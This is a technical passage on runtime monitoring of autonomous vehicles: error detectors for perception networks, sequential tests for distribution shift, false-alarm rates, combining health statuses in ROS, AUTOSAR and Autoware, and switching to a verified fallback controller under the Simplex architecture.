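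Engineers can also improve the same detectors without new data by leaving out misclassified images when fitting them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a detector fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe data. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out, the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose only from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

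### Calibrated uncertainty

A network that classifies images usually converts its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is its confidence. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.

Many networks are overconfident, and temperature scaling is a simple correction. Suppose a network gives an image a raw score of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "post", which converts to a confidence of 95%. On labelled images kept back from training, engineers find that answers given with about that confidence are right only 82% of the time. They divide all raw scores by a constant, in this case 2, which lowers the confidence to 82%. With two classes, this doesn't change the ranking of images by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does.

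Some methods output a set of possible labels instead of a single label, with the set large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, added artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images and checked whether such sets still included the right label. They treated a drop of 5 percentage points in that rate as significant, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused one.

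Calibration does little to help with objects the network fails to detect, because the network gives them no confidence score. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether the highest confidence score in a lidar frame, a single sweep of the sensor, could reveal that the network had missed an object elsewhere in the frame. A low maximum predicted missed objects worse than chance, probably because the network misses more objects in crowded scenes, which are also more likely to contain at least one object that it detects with high confidence.

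### Disagreement between models or sensors

A second network can sometimes detect objects that the first one missed. The monitor runs both networks on the same scene, matches the objects they detect by position and type, and gives a warning if only one network detects an object. It can also compare sensors, for instance by checking whether the lidar measures something solid where the camera network reports clear road.

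A monitor that compares two networks' outputs can't detect mistakes that both networks make. If each network misses 1% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times, and the monitor can catch all the other misses. If half of each network's misses are of the same pedestrians, perhaps because both have trouble detecting people in dark clothing, both miss about 1 pedestrian in 200, which is 50 times as many. Networks trained on the same images are especially likely to share weaknesses. Separate sensors should share fewer, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost.

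*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one monitor that compares different perception networks and a second that looks for new objects or known objects behaving in unfamiliar ways. In a first evaluation, the comparison found inconsistencies between the networks, and the system saved the scenes for later training. The evaluation considered each monitor separately. It was qualitative, so it gives no rate of missed detections or false alarms. The researchers plan to measure performance on public roads.

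### Estimating accuracy without labels

Warnings about single images are less useful to an operator who wants to know whether a network is good enough for a new town. A label is the right answer for an image, usually supplied by a person, and a new town's images have none. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, estimate accuracy on such data in four steps:

1. For each image in a labelled set kept back from training, they collect signals from the network, such as its confidence and how evenly it spreads its scores over the classes.
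2. They fit a simple statistical model that converts these signals into a probability that the network's answer is correct.
3. They calculate this probability for every image in a separate labelled test set and in the new, unlabelled data. The two averages are estimates of accuracy.
4. They test whether the data rule out a drop in accuracy larger than a chosen margin. If so, the output is "suitable". If not, it is "inconclusive".

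Suppose the estimates are 94% for the test set and 92.5% for the new town, and the margin is 3 points. With thousands of images, the test could probably rule out a drop of more than 3 points, but with 50 the result would be "inconclusive". The test requires evidence that the drop is within the margin, which seems right for a decision about where a vehicle may drive.

The filter keeps the probability of wrongly declaring a network suitable at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee requires the probabilities from step 2 to be calibrated on the new data as well as the old, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the two datasets differ. Assuming calibration is reasonable if the new data are a subgroup of the old, such as night-time images when the labelled set already contains plenty of them. Otherwise, they suggest regularly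 checking some labelled data and using a stricter margin.

They ran about 29,000 experiments on public datasets with real differences in time, place and population. On one dataset for classifying land use, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. Mud on a lens would be a harder test. If it hid a pedestrian completely, the network might be as confident as on an empty road, and the estimated accuracy would stay high.

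### Tracking the error rate over a deployment

An operator will want to repeat such checks for as long as the shuttle runs, but ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall risk rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard test with a 10% limit on false alarms, repeating it as up to 1,000 observations arrived. The share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Splitting the 10% among all the repetitions restores the limit but makes the test slower to detect a real problem.

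Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however long the series continues. The monitor calculates an upper bound *U* on the model's error rate in its original tests and, after each new labelled example, a lower bound *L*ₜ on its average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U* + *ε*

where *ε* is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. If *U* is 3% and *ε* is 5 points, the alarm sounds once the data show that the average error rate since deployment is above 8%. If the true average never rises by more than *ε*, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most *δ*, a limit that the operator chooses.

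This guarantee holds for any kind of distribution shift, even one that keeps changing. It requires an error measure with a fixed maximum, independent observations, and true labels, which may arrive late. A shuttle operator could meet the last two requirements by having people label a few widely separated images each day. The separation matters because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and therefore far from independent.

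People can't reliably judge which changes will harm a model, which is one reason to track its errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down looked the least harmful to a person, but only this distortion consistently triggered the alarm.

A disadvantage is that a long good record can hide a new problem. Suppose the network's error rate is 2% over 10,000 labelled images, then jumps to 20%. The average since deployment takes another 5,000 images to reach 8%, and allowing for statistical uncertainty makes the delay longer. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/*δ* observations before a false alarm. With *δ* = 1%, that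 is only 100 observations, so *δ* has to be much smaller.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting method called a conformal test martingale. The monitor scores how badly the model predicted each new labelled example, then calculates *p*, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as bad. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that *p* will be small. In a simple version, each result multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − *p*, so *p* = 0.05 turns one dollar into $1.45 and *p* = 0.95 turns it into 55 cents. If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching *c* dollars is at most 1/*c*. An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if nothing has changed. Thirteen results of 0.05 in a row would trigger it.

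The standard version also reacts to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a hospital whose patients become younger. If young patients were common in the training data and are easier to predict, an alarm is unnecessary. Their method therefore gives more weight to past scores from patients who resemble the current ones. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, such as patients' ages, to help identify the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the patients have probably become too different from those in the training data. If only the main one does, the link between age and illness may have changed, for instance because of a new infection that is severe in children.

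With the false-alarm probability limited to 1%, the method detected a harmful change in medical-spending data after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Both methods used true labels. The weighted version's guarantee holds if the relationship between inputs and labels is unchanged, the weights are correct, and the next observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones once their values are known. Early versions of the paper omitted the last condition, which Prinster and colleagues added after finding a counterexample with three observations. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments. That condition would rule out raw video, in which each frame depends mostly on the one just before it.

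### Sequential tests with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error from the input alone. Its estimates can be poor as long as they tend to be higher when the true error is higher. On labelled data, the researchers choose a threshold that flags many of the serious errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. During deployment they count the flags and use the inequality

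share of serious errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly

Suppose that the first model made serious errors on 10% of the labelled images and the second wrongly flagged 2%. If the second now flags 25% of images, the first should be making serious errors on at least 23%, and the monitor raises an alarm once there is enough data to be confident of the increase. The limit on false alarms depends on the average share flagged wrongly staying at or below 2%. If a film of dirt made the second model flag images that the first still handled well, the share flagged wrongly might be 15%. The first model might then be making serious errors on as few as 10% of images, as before, and the alarm could be false.

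On four datasets of housing, bicycle hire, credit and health records, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, 2% of its alarms were false but it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although the researchers counted any increase in error, however small, as harmful.

A few true labels can remove the need for that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and a small labelled sample to correct that model's bias. Suppose the shuttle's network has an error rate of 3% on 10,000 images, judged by the other model's labels. On 200 images that people have also labelled, the error rate is 4% by the model's labels and 6% by the people's. The corrected estimate is 3% + (6%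 − 4%) = 5%. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the other model is, provided the 200 images are a fair sample. If people labelled only images from dry days, the correction would be wrong for wet days.

All of these sequential tests limit false alarms, but none limits the chance of missing a real problem. They tend to detect worse problems sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for its own test, the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in error. A test that needs a hundred labelled observations can help an operator decide whether to retrain a network or withdraw it from a route, but it cannot help a shuttle decide whether to rely on its current image.

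### Rare failures and false alarms

That decision requires a monitor that judges each frame, and most frames are fine. Suppose the shuttle's network is unreliable on 1 frame in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of those frames while giving a false alarm on 5% of the others. Over 1,000,000 frames:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 1,000 | 950 |
| Reliable | 999,000 | 49,950 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are right, or about 1.9%, so a supervisor who checked them all would find about 53 false alarms for every real one. The share is this low because failures are rare, and it would be even lower for a network that failed less often. If the network were unreliable on 1 frame in 10,000, only about 0.2% of alarms would be right.

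*EvoEye* (2026) is a monitor that looks for approaching safety violations in Baidu's Apollo driving software. It was compared with other monitors at thresholds set to target false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Even at 1%, a monitor making ten independent decisions a second would produce 360 false alarms an hour.

Pooling several frames can help, but as with repeated exceedances in a residual test, the gain depends on independent errors. Suppose the shuttle groups its frames into blocks of ten, each lasting one second, and responds only if at least five frames in a block trigger an alarm. Suppose also that the 1,000 unreliable frames fill 100 complete blocks. The result depends on what causes the false alarms:

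| Errors within a block | Unreliable blocks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 100 of 100 | 6 | 94% |
| Low sun causes false alarms throughout 1% of reliable blocks; other errors are independent | 100 of 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| The same in all ten frames | 95 of 100 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The monitor has the same 5% false-alarm rate per frame in every row. If its errors persist throughout a ten-frame block, pooling the frames gains nothing, because together they contain no more information than one frame. A cause of such errors that affects only 1% of blocks removes most of the benefit.

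Collecting five alarms takes half a second, and a shuttle at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. If each of the 1,000 unreliable frames were in a different block, the rule would detect fewer than one of them on average.

### A 2026 test on road data

Yatbaz and colleagues measured how much pooling helps. Their monitor, TRIM, checks CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in lidar data. TRIM summarises the activity inside two early stages of CenterPoint with simple statistics, such as averages and maximums. It passes the summaries of four successive frames to a small second network, which estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed something.

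They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives with labels every half second. A frame counted as an error if CenterPoint had no matching detection within 3 metres of a labelled road user in the corridor ahead, which extended 50 metres forward and 5.5 metres to each side. There were 918 such frames, or about 15%. These counts follow from the published rates:

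| Share of error frames detected | Error frames missed | False alarms among 5,101 other frames | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 184 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 92 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 46 | 3,872 | 18% |

An alarm on every frame would be right 15% of the time, so the monitor adds very little at the 95% setting. If CenterPoint missed something in only 1 frame in 1,000 and the monitor's rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 800 would be right.

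Using four frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate at the 95% setting from 81.8% to 75.9%. This is far less than independent errors would allow, presumably because frames half a second apart show much the same scene. Longer sequences of up to eight frames hardly improved the monitor's overall ability to tell error frames from the rest.

The test covers one dataset and one detector. Its definition of an error is broad because it includes road users that CenterPoint found but placed more than 3 metres from their true positions, and the results changed when the researchers used a different distance. The monitor needs little computation, as the second network takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining the monitor's output with other evidence about the vehicle's condition instead of using it alone as an alarm.

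## Combining health signals into one declared state

The shuttle has a heartbeat monitor for each computer, a blockage detector for each camera, a residual test for its speed and a monitor that estimates whether its network has missed a pedestrian. The software that decides what the shuttle may do needs a single declared state, so a program has to translate these outputs into a common set of statuses and combine them. The program can lose information at either step.

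### Status vocabularies

Chemical plants have a similar problem, because one control room may watch thousands of instruments from many manufacturers. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends four signals in its document NE 107:

- **Failure:** the measurement is invalid because the device, or something connected to it, is broken.
- **Function check:** the measurement is temporarily invalid because someone is working on the device.
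- **Out of specification:** the device is operating outside its permitted range, so the measurement may be inaccurate.
- **Maintenance required:** the measurement is still valid, but the device will soon need attention.

NE 107 distinguishes a broken flow meter, which needs repair, from one that is too hot, which may recover by itself when the liquid cools.

The Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that passes messages between a robot's programs, ranks problems by severity. *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?* (2026), a discussion started by the developers of the fault-recording tool ros2_medkit, traces this ranking to a 2010 specification with three levels: OK, warning and error. ROS now has a fourth, "stale", for a component that has stopped sending updates. The same level, error, could cover both a dead camera and a rain gauge reading above its limit. The message can include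 an explanation, but only as free text, which people can read and other programs mostly ignore.

*Explanation of System Health Monitoring* (2021), published by the vehicle software standards partnership AUTOSAR, describes a health indicator made up of performance, reliability and subsystem state. In its example for a group of sensors, performance depends on whether the sensor program runs on time, and reliability on how well the sensors agree. The subsystem state shows whether at least one plausible sensor is still working adequately. AUTOSAR offers this as a hint for developers and has not standardised the calculation.

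The three vocabularies would describe the shuttle's possible problems as follows:

| Problem | NE 107 | ROS | AUTOSAR's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera is dead | Failure | Error | Poor performance, but the subsystem is available if another plausible sensor works |
| Rain exceeds the sensors' limits | Out of specification | Warning or error | No separate value, though reliability falls if the sensors disagree |
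| A technician has switched off a check | Function check | No separate level | Good performance |
| The lens washer is nearly worn out | Maintenance required | Warning | No separate value |
| Nobody has tested the shuttle in this rain | None | None | None |

If "error" can mean either "broken" or "outside specification", the software that receives it cannot determine whether to lift a restriction when the weather clears or only after a repair. AUTOSAR's treatment of a switched-off check is also questionable, because skipping a check is not evidence of good performance. None of the vocabularies has a status for missing test evidence, so the shuttle's makers would have to add one.

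AUTOSAR's indicator does have a practical advantage because a program can attach it to the data it sends. The shuttle's planning software could send the steering and brakes a path with an indicator of how far to trust it. The receiving software could then check the path more strictly when the indicator was poor, without knowing which sensors had contributed. Schubert and colleagues mention a similar design in which a vehicle's programs exchange a "quality vector" of separate performance indicators.

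### Worst signal, redundancy logic and weighted scores

Suppose the shuttle's posture depends on ten components: four cameras, a radar, a lidar, satellite positioning, steering, brakes and the radio link to the control room. A program could combine their statuses by adopting the worst one. It could instead account for redundancy by requiring three of the four cameras, either the lidar or the radar, and everything else. Or it could average the ten components' health scores with equal weights. A component at 85% gives a warning, and the muddy camera counts as failed.

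| Situation | Worst signal | Redundancy logic | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One muddy camera | Error | OK | 90% |
| Lidar and radar both fail | Error | Error | 80% |
| Brakes fail | Error | Error | 90% |
| All ten components at 85% | Warning | Warning | 85% |

The worst-signal rule, which gives a group the status of its worst member, is simple and cannot hide an error. ROS's *The diagnostic_aggregator package* describes a program that groups a robot's statuses and normally follows this rule. In its example, an error in the left camera makes the robot's whole left side show an error. This helps a person find the fault, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep driving, because a muddy camera and failed brakes produce the same status. An operator whose shuttles show an error for every dirty lens will soon want to override that status.

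The rule works better if it compares actions instead of statuses. On the NASA drone that Ancel and colleagues tested, each hazard monitor recommends a manoeuvre and the software chooses the most urgent one, ranking immediate landing first, then flying to an assigned landing point, then hovering. If the battery is low and a building is close, the drone lands without the software having to judge which hazard is worse.

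Redundancy logic treats the muddy camera and the brakes differently, but it works only if the designers are right about which components can replace others. The lidar can stand in for the radar only if it detects obstacles well enough alone, including in rain. Similarly, reporting "OK" with one muddy camera is correct only if three cameras are enough, and every test used four clean ones.

The logic can also hide the loss of a spare. If the radar fails and the lidar works, the result is still "OK", but a lidar failure would now leave the shuttle unable to detect obstacles. A better rule gives a warning when a spare is lost and an error when the function is lost. The software on the eight-motor NASA drone reports a warning if one motor is inoperative and a failure if more than one is.

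The weighted average performs worst. It gives a shuttle without brakes the same score as one with a muddy camera, and a better score than one that is slightly worn all over. Giving the brakes more weight solves this only for the brakes. If the shuttle may drive at 80% or above, losing a component can stop it only if that component carries more than 20% of the total weight. At most four components can carry that much, and a vehicle may have more than four that it cannot drive without. The score could still help an operator choose which shuttle to service first.

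AUTOSAR's reliability value is a more careful kind of weighted score. The software compares several sensors' measurements, selects one, and calculates

*R* = *α* × (agreeing sensors ÷ plausible sensors) − *β* × (implausible sensors ÷ plausible sensors)

where the developers choose *α* and *β*. Suppose the front left camera, radar and lidar all measure the distance to an object, *α* is 1, *β* is 0.5, and the selected sensor counts as agreeing with itself. If all three agree, *R* is 1. If the camera's value is implausible and the software rejects it, *R* is 2/2 − 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. If the camera's value is plausible but differs from the others, *R* is 2/3, or 0.67. The lower score makes sense because the software can ignore an obviously wrong value but cannot be sure who is right in a credible disagreement.

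However, the ratio ignores how many sensors there are. If the camera and radar were switched off and no longer counted, the lidar would be compared only with itself, so *R* would return to 1. If no sensor were plausible, the formula would divide by zero. AUTOSAR's separate subsystem state covers total loss, but developers would need another value to show that only one sensor was left.

### How Autoware combines its diagnostics

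Companies with driverless fleets publish little about how their systems combine health signals. Schubert and colleagues mention that Zoox has a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle, but they know of no public account of how such companies choose what to measure. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its documentation. Its *Node diagram* includes a program that combines diagnostics and another that handles emergency manoeuvres.

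The first program arranges its inputs in a graph. In the example in Autoware's *Diagnostics*, a camera reports an error. Perception depends on the camera and the lidar, so its status also changes to error. Autonomous driving depends on perception, localisation and the vehicle itself, so its status changes to error too. The emergency mode depends only on the vehicle, so it remains OK.

Autoware's *diagnostic_graph_aggregator* explains that the graph contains a separate tree for each operating mode, with AND and OR rules at the branches. The program therefore works out which modes the remaining parts can support. Autoware's *Tree tool* shows an example in which obstacle detection needs either the front lidar or the front radar, while estimating the vehicle's position needs the lidar on the roof. These are the results for several failures:

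| Failed parts | Autonomous driving | Pull over | Comfortable stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front lidar | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Roof lidar | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available | Available |
| Front lidar and front radar | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available |

A vehicle that can no longer determine its position can still brake gently in its lane, because that requires only obstacle detection. The example treats the emergency stop as always available, which assumes that the brakes work. The front lidar's failure changes nothing in the table, so an operator who saw only the available modes would not know that the vehicle had lost its backup sensor.

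The real configuration is stricter. According to Autoware's *Operation mode*, the standard setup makes autonomous driving available only when the diagnostics for the map, localisation, planning, perception, control, vehicle and system are all OK. Autoware refuses requests to enter an unavailable mode, and the operator can check the graph for the reason. The flags mark each mode only as available or unavailable, so a manufacturer that wanted to allow driving with reduced capability would have to represent it in some other way.

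The program for emergency manoeuvres reads these flags and selects a stop that is still possible. Autoware's *Fail-safe* lists its states as normal, operating, succeeded and failed. A comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop, but not the reverse. Pulling over is off in the standard setup. Another application can also request a manoeuvre, for example if it detects a problem that Autoware's monitors don't cover. The request enters the graph as an error and makes all four normal modes unavailable, including manual control by a remote operator, until the application cancels it.

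The graph includes only what developers put in it. The 2024 copy of the aggregator's documentation describes a separate channel for diagnostics that match nothing in the graph. If the shuttle's makers installed a new blockage detector but forgot to add it to the graph, its errors would go to that channel and would not affect which modes are available.

### Preventing the state from flickering

Measurements near a threshold can make the posture change back and forth. Suppose the shuttle's tests covered rain up to 2.5 mm per hour, and its gauge gives successive readings of 2.3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.2. With a single threshold at 2.5, the shuttle would change its posture four times, and its speed limit might change each time.

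Separate thresholds for entry and recovery prevent this repeated switching. The shuttle could enter the restricted state above 2.5 mm per hour and leave it only below 1.5, so the same readings would cause only one change. A dwell time, like the persistence setting on spacecraft limits, also helps. If the rain had to stay below 1.5 for ten minutes, a short lull would not end the restriction. The drawback is that the shuttle stays restricted for a while after it could have resumed normal driving.

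A dwell time before entering a restricted state is riskier than one before recovery, because the shuttle continues unrestricted during the wait. Entry should therefore usually be quick and recovery slow. The NASA drone's rules similarly let it switch to an immediate landing from any state, but it can resume its flight plan only with healthy navigation, valid waypoints and the pilot's permission.

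Autoware lets short faults clear by themselves but holds longer ones until someone resets them. Its documentation gives an example with two errors, one lasting 0.5 seconds and the other 1.5 seconds. With a latch time of one second, only the longer error locks the status. With a latch time of two seconds, neither does, although the errors add up to two seconds, because the timer restarts with each error. Similarly, Autoware's *mrm_handler* by default prevents the vehicle from returning to normal by itself after an emergency of more than five seconds.

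A loose connector that repeatedly failed for 0.9 seconds at a time would never trigger the one-second latch, but counting failures can catch it. *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?* describes a rover whose gyroscope reported left turns as right turns for months. Both the gyroscope and the wheel sensors had a status of OK, and people twice blamed the wheels. A developer wrote a check that compared the gyroscope with the wheel sensors whenever both measured a clear turn. It required three continuous seconds of disagreement and never gave a warning, even on a recording with the fault inserted. The person steering the rover constantly corrected its course, so the longest unbroken turn lasted 0.9 seconds.

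The developer then counted each sample during a turn as a vote and set the alarm to go off after 200 votes if 80% showed disagreement. On the same recording, the sensors disagreed in 6% of votes when the gyroscope was correct and 80% when it was reversed. Counting votes clearly separates the two cases, but an alarm level nearer the middle of that range would be safer, because a slightly noisier recording of the same fault might fall below 80%.

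### Why silence means "unknown"

A missing warning can mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the component it checks. If a blown fuse cuts power to both the radar and its monitor, a program that assumes the radar is healthy unless it receives a warning will report a healthy radar when the radar has failed. When a monitor sends nothing, the program must therefore declare the component's state "unknown".

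"Unknown" should also remain distinct from "failed", because the two combine differently:

| Lidar | Radar | If either is enough | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Unknown | Healthy | Unknown |
| Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Failed |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the first row, the shuttle can still detect obstacles, but its message should list the state of its spare as unknown. The shuttle's gates determine what it may do with an unknown capability.

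ROS has sometimes reported a silent component as an error. The user question *Why diagnostic_aggregator returns ERROR instead of STALE in some cases?* quotes older code in which a group became stale only if all its members were. A group with one silent member and several healthy ones could show an error although no member had reported one. This was cautious, but the user reasonably found it misleading. A technician would look for a broken part when the problem might be a stopped program.

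The timeout determines how long a component can be silent before its state becomes "unknown". An older Autoware monitor waited one second for a required diagnostic. The ROS aggregator waits five seconds for components that nobody has assigned to a group, and the shuttle travels 42 metres in that time. Autoware's emergency program has a separate timeout for the combined result and orders an emergency stop if it receives no information about available modes for more than half a second. This protects the vehicle if the aggregator crashes.

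AUTOSAR calls its central health monitor a single point of failure and suggests a backup that takes over when the indicators stop arriving. The designers could appoint the backup in advance, or let the computers choose the healthiest among themselves when the main monitor fails. While they choose, the vehicle has no health monitoring, so its posture would have to be "unknown".

A sensor that stopped reporting also differs from one that never reported. A sensor that has been silent since the shuttle started may be missing from the configuration, whereas one that stops during a trip has probably lost power or crashed. To detect a sensor that never reported, the software needs a list of every sensor that should report. ROS developers in the 2026 discussion also disagreed about how to treat expected silence. The ros2_medkit tool treats a stale component as critical by default, but satellite positioning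 on an outdoor robot goes stale whenever the signal is blocked. The developers agreed that it was better to suspend the fault check during a blackout. For the shuttle, that would avoid sending a technician to a working receiver, but the posture should still show that positioning is lost.

A monitor can report "OK" even when it is unable to give a warning. The rover's developer had a check that rejected satellite positions if they differed too much from the expected one. During one run, the largest difference score was 0.42 and the threshold was 16.27, so every position passed, which looked like good reception. When the developer inserted a false jump of 15 metres into the recording, the check accepted it and the estimated position moved by 4.5 metres. Only a jump of 30 metres caused a rejection. Inserting known faults of several sizes is a good way to test whether a monitor can detect them.

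### What a posture message should contain

A single word such as "degraded" is enough for a simple gate but not for a supervisor. A ROS status contains a level, a name, a text message, a hardware identifier and a list of extra values. The ros2_medkit fault record also includes when the fault first and last occurred and how often it occurred. Neither has a standard field for the remaining capability or the condition for recovery.

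The shuttle's message needs one overall state, the software version and a separate entry for each cause, since causes can begin and end at different times. This afternoon the overall state is "degraded", the software version might be 4.7.1, and the message could contain these two entries:

| Field | Blocked camera | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | Part of the front left camera's view | No loss measured, but performance in this rain is untested |
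| Remaining capability | Three clear cameras, radar and lidar; performance in this combination untested | All sensors work; tests support driving only in rain up to 2.5 mm per hour |
| Cause | Blocked lens, probably mud | Rainfall of 4 mm per hour |
| Confidence | High that the view is blocked, low that mud is the cause | High; the gauge has passed its checks |
| Time of onset | 15:42 | 15:10 |
| Data age | 0.2 seconds | 60 seconds |
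| Condition for recovery | A technician cleans the lens and the detector finds no blockage for one minute | Rain stays below 1.5 mm per hour for ten minutes |

The time of onset shows how long the problem has lasted, and the data age shows whether the entry is still current. A control room that received only the onset time could mistake an old message for a fresh one after losing the radio link. The program should resend the message at regular intervals even if nothing changes, and the control room should display "unknown" when the messages stop arriving.

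A message that reports a confidence level should specify what the confidence refers to. For example, "90%" could mean that the camera is probably blocked or that mud is probably the cause, and in either case the number would have to be calibrated. If the cause is unknown, the message should list it as unknown.

The software version matters because an update can change what a status means. ROS's *Changelog for package diagnostic_aggregator* (2025) lists a March 2024 release that changed when silent components count as an error. An operator who compared error counts before and after such an update might see an improvement even though the robots were no healthier.

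## Deciding what a degraded system may still do

The shuttle's posture message now lists a blocked camera and rain that nobody has tested the shuttle in. The shuttle's gates determine whether it may carry on, and that decision should depend partly on where it is. A muddy camera might justify keeping the shuttle in its depot, but not abandoning a trip halfway round the loop with passengers aboard.

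### Before a trip, before an action and on the way

Airlines use a minimum equipment list to decide whether an aircraft with broken equipment may depart. The list names the items that may be out of order and the conditions that then apply, such as avoiding icy cloud if part of the de-icing system has failed. It also limits how long the airline may postpone the repair, commonly to 3, 10 or 120 days. If an item breaks in flight, the crew follow separate procedures because they cannot stop for a repair.

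PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a similar gate before take-off. Arming a drone lets its motors spin, and PX4 blocks arming if its checks find a problem with, for example, the sensors or the position estimate. The checks depend on the flight mode, so a drone without a position fix may be able to take off under manual control but not on an automatic mission. PX4 applies different rules in the air, because switching off the motors when a pre-arming check no longer passed would make the drone fall. These rules, called failsafes, might send a drone home when its battery is low.

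Refusing to start is usually less disruptive than stopping midway. A shuttle in its depot is already safe, with a technician nearby and nobody aboard. If it stops on the loop, it may block a lane, and someone has to collect the passengers. Permission to continue therefore needs its own, more lenient rule. Under the starting rule, a shuttle would strand people over faults that would not stop it from safely reaching the next stop. The lenient rule would not suit the depot, because shuttles would leave with lenses that a technician could have cleaned in a minute.

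Permission to continue should also expire, or the shuttle could keep running all day with a muddy camera. A sensible limit is the next stop, where passengers can get off and the rule for starting a trip can apply again.

Some checks apply to a single action. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing checks concern immediate safety, such as whether a manoeuvre would cause a collision. It adds a check on whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after carrying out a command, given the remaining checkpoints, the areas to avoid and the remaining budget. For example, a detour might be free of obstacles but leave a shuttle without enough battery to return to the depot.

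An action can also leave the system without a fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an automated vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD) and calls a remote operator to drive it through. If the radio link fails among the roadworks, the operator cannot steer, and the vehicle's own software was not designed to drive there. The vehicle could hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. The decision to proceed therefore has to be made before the vehicle enters the roadworks. Under the paper's proposal, it may enter only if a dedicated on-board system could bring it to a suitable stop there without the link.

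The checks a gate should make depend on the action it would permit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* notes that after some faults a vehicle is expected to keep driving with reduced capability, while after others it only has to reach its minimal risk condition. Reaching that condition requires fewer working parts, so Autoware assesses driving and stopping separately.

### Switching to a simpler controller

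If a gate forbids normal driving while the shuttle is moving, something else has to control the shuttle. In the Simplex architecture, a simpler controller that engineers have verified to be safe takes over. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

For example, a fast new sorting program may contain errors, but checking that its output is in order and contains the same items as before is easy. The output usually passes, so sorting is usually fast. If it fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list again, so the final result is always right.

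A vehicle cannot take back a bad turn, so it has to switch controllers before the error happens. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, designed such a system for a delivery robot on a pavement about 2 metres wide. Its high-performance controller, *C*ₚ, is a neural network that learned to follow a path by trial and error. Its high-assurance controller, *C*ₐ, steers towards a point further along the path and slows down near obstacles. A decision module chooses between them:

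1. It predicts the robot's state, including its position and heading, one control step ahead if *C*ₚ's command goes through.
2. It checks whether the predicted state *x*′ lies in the recoverable region *X*ₛ, the set of states from which *C*ₐ can bring the robot back to its path without breaking a safety limit.
3. It lets *C*ₚ drive if *x*′ is in *X*ₛ and at least a waiting time *T* has passed since *C*ₐ last took over. Otherwise *C*ₐ drives.

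The recoverable region is smaller than the area in which the robot is currently safe. Jäger and colleagues require the robot to stay within 1 metre of its path. At its top speed of 1 m/s and fastest turning rate of 0.5 radians per second, its turning radius is 2 metres. Suppose it is travelling at top speed, 0.8 metres from the path and heading away from it at 30 degrees. The robot is still within the limit, but it is too late to switch unless it also slows down, because even if it starts turning back immediately, it will drift another 27 centimetres outwards and cross the limit before it runs parallel to the path.

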